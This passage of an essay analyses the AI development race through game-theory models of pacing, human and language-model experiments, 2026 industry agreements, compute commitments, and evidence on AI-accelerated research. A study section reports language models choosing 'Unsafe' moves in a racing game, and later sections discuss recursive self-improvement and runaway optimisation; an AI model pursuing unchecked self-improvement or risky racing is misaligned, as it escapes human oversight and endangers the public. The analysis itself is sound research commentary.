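| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 5% a year | Full speed only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% a year | Full speed and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 15% a year | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 10% a year and a discount rate of 15%, a firm is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both firms pace, but only 6.7 times if both go at full speed. Even so, each would go at full speed if it expected the other to. A firm that tries pacing alone can lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader paces until a rival that refuses to pace catches up, then stops pacing, and earns about 1.5% less than if it had never tried.

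The middle row of the table describes a more hopeful situation than the prisoner's dilemma, which people often use to describe the AI race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The situation in the middle row is closer to that of two neighbours who both like quiet but will each play loud music if the other does. They could end up with quiet or noise, depending on what each expects the other to do, and a conversation might be enough to change the outcome.

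Pacing lasts in this model because the firms respond to each other. A firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits, and then they advance together. The firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to go at full speed permanently if either stops pacing. But the leader will wait only if the frontier isn't too far above the threshold. Otherwise it would lose too much growth and be exposed to danger for too long while waiting, so it keeps advancing. Two firms that could have paced early on may therefore be unable to do so once the frontier has moved further.

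Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth. Patience also helps if the hazard rises with distance, since patient firms care more about the larger dangers that come later in a race. Neither guarantees restraint. When the hazard rises in proportion to distance, full speed can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

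Which row a real company is in depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Gan uses a 75% probability over 18 months, which averages out to a hazard of about 92% a year, far above both cutoffs in the example. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). A risk of exactly 10% averages out to only about 1% a year, which is in the top row. Smaller disasters could also ruin a company, so the hazard to its profits should be higher. But the cutoffs rise with the growth at stake, and AI companies hope for growth of much more than 10% a year.

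In the top row, the two firms wouldn't want a pacing rule even if it bound them both. The danger might still be far too high for everyone else, because Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms considered the wider losses.

### Progress that rivals can't see

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. But AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. In their setup, only deployed models earn money, create danger and become visible to the rival.

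A firm that has promised to pace can now go at full speed in secret for a time *L* before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can then go at full speed too, but it can only match the cheater's speed, so the lead is permanent. A longer lag makes the lead larger and cheating more tempting.

Between the two cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is below a limit. With the example's numbers and a 15% discount rate, that limit is about one year when the hazard is 6% a year and nearly six years when it is 10%. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than full speed. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last whatever the lag, because a firm would rather stay at the threshold even if its rival didn't.

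Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff of the evaluation group METR, could shorten the lag by making internal progress visible. This is compatible with the result of Armstrong and colleagues that public knowledge of capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous, because in their model teams choose their safety levels only once, and a leader who learns that its rival is close can only cut corners. When firms can respond over time, the same knowledge lets them catch a cheater early, which makes cheating less attractive.

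The assumption that an unreleased AI model creates no danger is doubtful. Gan treats training a stronger model as dangerous in itself. The theoretical model also includes only two firms, both of which know the safety threshold. With more companies, each would have more rivals to watch, and they would probably disagree about how much capability is safe.

### People in the role of AI companies

Some experimental evidence bears on whether people respond to rivals in this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played one race against another participant, with both acting as companies developing a technology.

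In each round, the players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got half each.

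Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds would face a 30% risk if the maximum was 60%.

Two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units over the expected nine rounds. Two who always chose Unsafe would each expect 61 units under the 10% maximum, 27 under the 60% maximum and 7 under the 90% maximum. But a player whose rival always chose Safe needed only one Unsafe choice to win the race. Under the 90% maximum, that choice would raise the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99 units.

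From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time under the 10% maximum, 55.8% under 60% and 56.4% under 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. In the 10% treatment, which they added later, players chose Unsafe significantly more often in simple comparisons, but not in regressions that adjusted for players' backgrounds and attitudes to risk. Players' willingness to gamble in a preliminary test did not predict their choices in the race.

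The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was roughly level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Pacing depends on this kind of response, since a player who copies haste will usually copy restraint too. It also means one Unsafe choice can set off a series of them.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who fell behind took more risks. This effect was statistically significant in one of the two full regressions (*p* = 0.048) but not the other (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after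 their main predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal. A player's earlier choices also determine who is ahead.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. It also included no risk of shared catastrophe. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk and done well, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model one firm's haste can ruin both, so each has a reason to want the other to be careful. The players couldn't talk to each other, and they chose for themselves, with a few pounds at stake and no investors to answer to.

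### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Both researchers from the human experiment also worked on this study. The comparison covered the first five rounds of 60 player histories for each of seven models. People had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time in those rounds. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time, and its Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time.

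GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54%, was the closest to people's, but it played differently. The opponent's previous move carried 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of people's choices, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 4% for GPT-5-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51%, although it chose Unsafe far less often. People also varied more: Pham and colleagues sorted the histories into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's histories fell into three. The models played against copies of themselves, which probably exaggerated the differences between models, since a cautious model met only cautious opponents.

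The models' choices also depended heavily on how Pham and colleagues described the company's executive. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking of six versions raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The only full comprehension test was of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

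GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16% of its decisions in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it in 84% to 87% of its decisions across the same races. These races are a poor test of the theoretical result that more competitors mean more danger, because the payoffs changed with the number of players.

The human experiment makes it somewhat more plausible that the people who run AI companies would respond to each other's restraint. The study of language models adds little support for this, though it would matter more if companies began to leave such decisions to their models. The events of 2026 are more useful evidence about the companies themselves.

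### From the July letter to the White House Accord

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter. They asked the US government to back international work on tools that would make a deliberate slowdown in AI possible. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 people had signed within days. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. By mid-September the letter had 1,386 signatures.

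The request for tools fits the theory well. A company that can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to an agreed pace has little reason to do so itself, so ways of checking may have to come before any agreement on pace.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was right though the details needed work. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

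If the companies are in the middle row of the table, such statements could do some good even without legal force, because each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. But a company that planned to continue at full speed could easily make the same statements, since it would also like its rivals to slow down. The commitment on evaluators is more informative, although it doesn't oblige either company to slow down. This access could shorten the lag before rivals discover a secret advance, provided that the evaluators may tell somebody outside the company what they find.

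On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord describes four layers of control: each company's internal safeguards, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Law of Stop* (2026), a comparison of laws on halting AI systems, notes that the signatories say only that they "believe" each company should adopt these measures, and that the text has no provision for halting or shutting anything down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) adds that the Accord reserves no computing power for safety research.

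According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards to follow in January. These deadlines make the Accord more concrete, but they concern how well each company controls its models rather than how fast it develops them.

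### Audits without a speed limit

Gan expects the Accord to leave the race unchanged, because audits don't change what a company gains by arriving early. Audits may lead a company to take more care, which lowers the danger at any given speed. But each month of delay then prevents less harm, so the company has less reason to wait.

In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes a quarter more productive. If the companies kept to their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of computing power that goes into capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the improvement is lost. Audits that made safety work more effective would therefore still be worth having, even though the companies would go faster.

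Gan also expects a voluntary promise about speed to fail, because at the pace that suits the companies as a group, each could gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic because the firms in their model can see a broken promise and respond to it. Their argument suggests a use for audits that Gan's model leaves out. An auditor would make cheating harder by telling rivals, or a regulator they trusted, how far a company's internal models had advanced, but not by reporting only to the company's own board.

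In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further than the Accord. It outlined legislation that would require frontier companies to have risk assessments, outside testing and in-house evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

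The wait limits speed, and if it became law it would be close to a common rule for American companies. Its effect would probably be modest if it applied only once. If it delayed every company by two or three months and worked like the slower research in Gan's model, it would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. Several waits, one before each large step, would lower it further. Companies in other countries would not have to wait unless their governments adopted similar rules.

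### Cartel or capture

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the suit and said that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

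The subscribers' worry has some basis in the theory, because Gan's common rule is the one that suits the companies best, and a cartel would choose the same way. But an ordinary cartel profits by selling less at a higher price. Under Gan's rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months, customers' share of computing power rises from 45% to about 87%, so they get more of a service that improves more slowly. The companies gain from the delay mainly because it makes a shared disaster less likely.

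Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't need an agreement, because each watches the other and responds. American courts have generally been more lenient towards rivals who follow one another's public conduct than towards rivals who make a deal. But the measures that would make pacing more reliable, such as sharing information about unreleased models, look more like a deal. The government could reduce this problem without changing the law. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

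Legislation would avoid the need for a private agreement, but critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among these critics. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Established companies can afford assessors and evaluators more easily than newcomers can, and slower progress at the frontier gives them longer to profit from the models they already have.

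One reply is that Amodei's proposals apply to companies at the frontier, so a small firm with weaker models would escape most of the burden. Another is that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader loses its lead under pacing because it waits while its rival catches up. A company that wanted only to stay ahead would be unwise to ask for that. This second reply doesn't address newcomers, though, because the model has two firms and no way for a third to enter.

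Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors because crowded races are more dangerous. Supporters of restraint therefore can't easily dismiss the protection of established firms as a harmless side effect. Anyone who accepts Dziuda's argument has to defend some loss of competition for the sake of safety, and explain who would stop the remaining companies from abusing their position.

Much depends on which companies a rule would slow down. A mandatory wait for the company with the strongest model would slow the leader most, and its rivals could use the time to catch up. Requiring every developer to buy an expensive licence would hurt firms with no revenue yet the most.

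## How money and computing power feed further growth

Established AI companies have an advantage over newcomers partly because the money from one model helps pay for the next. A company spends capital on computing power, mostly by renting or building data centres full of specialised chips. It uses the chips to train better models and run them for customers. If customers pay more for the better models, investors see sales rising and put in more capital, which the company spends on more chips.

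Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Nolan's article on the company's updated share prospectus of 2 November (*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Anthropic attributed the rise to new models and products that led customers to use its services more. About 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from services that charge by use (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026), so a better model can raise sales quickly.

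Anthropic has so far spent little of its investors' money. In the third quarter, revenue covered nearly all of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses. The capital probably matters more as a guarantee to suppliers than as a way to pay expenses. A firm that builds data centres has little reason to sign a ten-year contract with a customer that might go bankrupt within two years, and a large bank balance makes bankruptcy seem less likely.

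OpenAI is still a private company and doesn't have to publish such accounts, but its valuation gives some idea of investors' confidence. The investment round it announced in February eventually reached $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion, according to the newsletter item *OpenAI Closes $122B Round at $852B Valuation*. The valuation reported in November was nearly 50% higher. Two of the largest investors also sell to AI companies. Nvidia makes chips, and Amazon rents out computing power. Some of their money is likely to come back to them as sales, which gives them a reason to invest that an ordinary shareholder doesn't have.

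Google can pay for chips with its advertising profits. It would probably keep earning much of this money for some time even if its AI models stopped improving, so its spending on AI could grow very fast without a feedback loop in which better models bring in the money for more chips.

### Models that help build their successors

The companies' own research creates a second loop. Engineers at an AI company use its latest model to write code and run experiments. If that speeds up their work, the next model arrives sooner and is better at the same tasks. The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve their successors with little or no human help. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop" in this way, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

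This loop can run faster than the first because nobody has to wait for customers or investors. It still needs money, since researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: a better model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a better model. A weakness in any step weakens the whole loop; for instance, extra labour is of little use if every experiment has to wait for chips.

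### A minimal model of growth

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of such a loop. It is only an illustration, with no company's data behind it. Let *R* be a company's resources, which could mean its computing power or its research capability, and suppose that they grow at the rate

d*R*/d*t* = *R*ᵐ.

The exponent *m* describes how strongly growth depends on a company's existing resources, *R*. If *m* is 0.5, a company with four times the resources gains new resources only twice as fast. If *m* is 1, it gains them four times as fast, and if *m* is 2, sixteen times as fast. Growth relative to existing resources is *R*ᵐ divided by *R*. As the company gets bigger, this ratio falls if *m* is below 1, stays constant if *m* is 1, and rises if *m* is above 1.

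The table starts each case from *R* = 1.

| *m* | *R* at time *t* | Time to grow from 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | *R* at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 4 |
| 1 | e*ᵗ* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | About 7.4 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | None: *R* diverges at time 1 |

At *m* = 2, every doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so well before time 1 the equation would stop describing the company, probably because the company had run out of chips or something else that the model leaves out.

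Values of *m* close to 1 are hard to tell apart early on. At time 2, *R* is about 6.2 for *m* = 0.9, 7.4 for *m* = 1 and 9.3 for *m* = 1.1. By time 10, *R* is about 1,000 for *m* = 0.9 and 22,000 for *m* = 1, and it diverges for *m* = 1.1. A few years of noisy measurements could therefore be consistent with very different futures.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published a direct measure of its progress in *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the *loss* of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors judge OpenAI's progress, but thought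 the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Pretraining loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in five or six months at the faster rate and in about three years at the slower one.

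A loop with *m* above 1 could produce this pattern, since progress sped up as the models improved, but so could OpenAI fixing a problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026 and then benefited from two years of ordinary human research all at once. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but thinks other explanations should have to be shown to be better.

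Toby Ord, a philosopher, has suggested that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of text was small. The Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the estimated speed-up also ranges from four to ten times, depending on how the curve is fitted. METR found no matching break in two broader indexes of AI capability. Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer output, so a model's scores could rise with little change in its loss.

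Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Kaplan pointed out that loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. That effect can be large. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

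Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. This makes the capital loop look somewhat weaker, because companies can buy chips more reliably than they can buy ideas. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

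### How much faster research has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best available estimate of the research loop's strength. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

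These numbers are very uncertain. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If each contributed half of the earlier growth, and compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

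Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, research output varies with the square root of each. Doubling output through labour alone then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

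The same calculation gives a reason to doubt that the loop will keep speeding itself up, because a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the pace of progress. Davidson now thinks that better models add much more research labour than he had believed. But he thinks METR's result is evidence only against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. A shortage of computing power might still cap progress at several times today's pace, and he concludes that it "could still go either way".

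In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a good deal.

Others doubt that automated research caused the speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were not yet good enough to explain the speed-up. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because the same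 technique produced results later there. On this account, each company sped up once rather than entering a self-reinforcing loop.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some support for this view. The research group fitted eight kinds of curve, including one that diverges in finite time, to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines fit those three best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. If each point on the scale takes the same percentage increase in underlying resources, a straight line corresponds to *m* = 1, and a steeper line means faster exponential growth. But several accelerating curves also did well, and the analysis dates from April, before many of the models that METR studied.

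Such tests also favour mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The extrapolations implied that, at an 80% success rate, models could complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI had found and 41 times as long as Google had. So a model's progress on benchmarks may overstate how much it helps to build its successor.

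### Bills that do not shrink

Both loops need chips, and companies reserve them years ahead. In its November filing, Anthropic disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. After that, the commitments up to 2030 average about $116 billion a year. It expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts without fixed amounts.

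Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", which means Anthropic may have to pay for computing power it doesn't use. Suppose a company has revenue of $120 a year and has agreed to pay $100 for computing power. If it holds back its next model and revenue falls to $90, a profit of $20 becomes a loss of $10, because the bill is still $100. Kahn (2026) observed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers are under no such obligation.

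Anthropic has a good commercial reason to sign these contracts. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and it blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more. Growth is cheaper under long contracts, but a company that has signed them also finds it harder to stop growing.

In Gan's model of the race, fixed bills would add to the cost of waiting another month, even under a common rule. Companies that could all slow down together would therefore choose a shorter delay than they would without those bills. A government may find it easier to get companies to accept such a rule before they sign the next round of contracts.

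A company that slows down its research can still use its chips to serve customers, as the companies in Gan's model do under a common rule. This works as long as customers still want the existing models, so the fixed bills are most dangerous to a company that slows down alone and then loses customers to a rival with a better model. The total also overstates how firmly Anthropic is bound, because about $213.8 billion of it is in arrangements with termination rights or conditions that must be met before they begin.

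### What could slow the growth

The high price of short-term computing power suggests that chips are already scarce. A company can outbid a rival for existing chips, but it can't pay to have a new chip factory built in a few months. Data centres also need electricity, and power stations and grid connections can take years to build. These limits probably restrain the capital loop more than the research loop, because better algorithms get more out of the chips a company already has. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

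Investors could lose patience before the supply of chips runs out. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes how both companies must persuade investors that growth will justify the expense while assuring governments that they are being careful. Anthropic, at least, could survive a long period of investor doubt. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised $81.3 billion when it went public. Together these would cover its commitments for more than two years without any revenue, though it would also have to pay staff and other costs. Impatient shareholders might still demand faster growth instead of restraint.

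Anthropic's sales may already show diminishing returns. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million. The equation predicts falling relative growth when *m* is below 1. But two quarters are far too few to estimate *m*, and Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth. Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

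### Fast growth and runaway optimisation

Growth this fast is runaway optimisation only if nothing inside the process stops it, so the value of *m* alone doesn't determine whether a company qualifies. At *m* = 0.5, a company's relative growth keeps slowing but its resources still increase without limit, so it could qualify if nobody inside would ever stop the growth. At *m* = 2, it would not qualify if its managers could stop the growth and did so in time.

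Anthropic meets the first part of the definition fairly clearly, since its models bring in money for more computing power and help research their successors. Its chip purchases alone don't show a drive for power, because any company with so many customers would need them. It is less clear whether the company has an internal brake. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A company in a race has good reason to take that position even if it is able to stop.

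Pachocki has proposed that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees problems with a limit on pretraining. In Lorica's summary, the limit would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Their next model might then be a larger advance than the one they had postponed.

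## What companies measure and reward, and what they neglect

Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining loss would lead companies to shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't measure. Similarly, if a company rewards its staff only for the part of their work it can measure, they do more of that part, and the rest can suffer even when everyone cares about it.

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) updated a collection of such cases first published in 1975. One American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained, but overpaid customers tended to keep quiet. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" They often couldn't tell from a doctor's statement which of two operations a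 patient had had, and writing to ask would have made it harder to meet their two-day target.

The same company hoped its raises would encourage good work, but they produced good attendance instead. It gave outstanding workers a 5% annual raise and nearly everyone else 4%, but anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise.

Kerr also lists common follies of management. Managers hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects. They hope to hear bad news early but reward people who bring good news, true or not. He traces such follies partly to a fondness for simple, objective measures and partly to some parts of a job being easier to see than others. He also blames hypocrisy, since the people who set the rewards may be getting exactly what they want. A company that praises safety and pays for speed may have made a mistake, or it may prefer speed.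 The pay scheme looks the same in both cases, so what managers do after seeing the results is more revealing.

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. An AI company might pay its researchers for fast progress and rely on their professional pride to keep them careful. Kerr accepts that some people do good work without a reward, but says that their employer is then only a "fortunate bystander". It is also unclear how careful researchers would remain out of pride if the reward for speed increased.

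### Two tasks and one bonus

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, an economics paper by Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Pay therefore affects both how hard the worker works and which tasks get the effort. The paper starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing.

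Suppose an engineer at an AI company puts effort *e*₁ into speed and *e*₂ into safety. The company pays a bonus *b* for each unit of speed. It can't measure the safety work, but the engineer cares about safety and gets an inner satisfaction worth *w* from each unit. The effort costs the engineer

(*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/2 + 0.5*e*₁*e*₂.

The last term makes the tasks compete, because work on one makes extra work on the other more tiring. The engineer adds effort to each task until another unit costs as much as it brings in:

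*b* = *e*₁ + 0.5*e*₂ and *w* = *e*₂ + 0.5*e*₁.

Solving the two equations gives *e*₁ = (*b* − 0.5*w*)/0.75 and *e*₂ = (*w* − 0.5*b*)/0.75, as long as neither is negative. In the table, *w* is 1.

| Bonus for speed, *b* | Effort on speed, *e*₁ | Effort on safety, *e*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The engineer cares about safety exactly as much in the last row as in the first. Total effort doubles, so a manager who looked only at that would be pleased. Hiring people who care more about safety would help, but the company would have to keep doing it as the bonus rose. To hold safety effort at 0.67 while the bonus rises from 1 to 2, it would need engineers with a *w* of 1.5.

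A bonus for speed displaces safety work, so a company that understands this should offer a smaller one. Suppose a unit of speed and a unit of safety are each worth 2 to the company. If safety didn't matter, the best bonus would be 2. Counting the displaced safety work, the company and the engineer together do best with a bonus of 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If a unit of safety is worth 3, they do best with no bonus.

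Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude, more generally, that the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it for effort. They prove that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer can measure one of the tasks well. This holds when effort moves freely between the tasks, the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, and people will do a fair amount of work without extra pay.

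The conclusion changes when work on one task makes the other easier, because a bonus for the first then also encourages the second. Some safety work at AI companies also improves the product, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably. The theory therefore predicts that companies will most neglect safety research that does nothing for the next release.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. AI companies do this to some extent when they set up separate safety teams. But the teams still share computing power and a release date, so somebody has to choose between them when their needs conflict.

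### What a proxy leaves out

In the example, measured speed is a proxy for everything the company wants, and a larger bonus means more optimisation pressure. It takes a further argument to show that the outcome can become worse than if the company had measured nothing.
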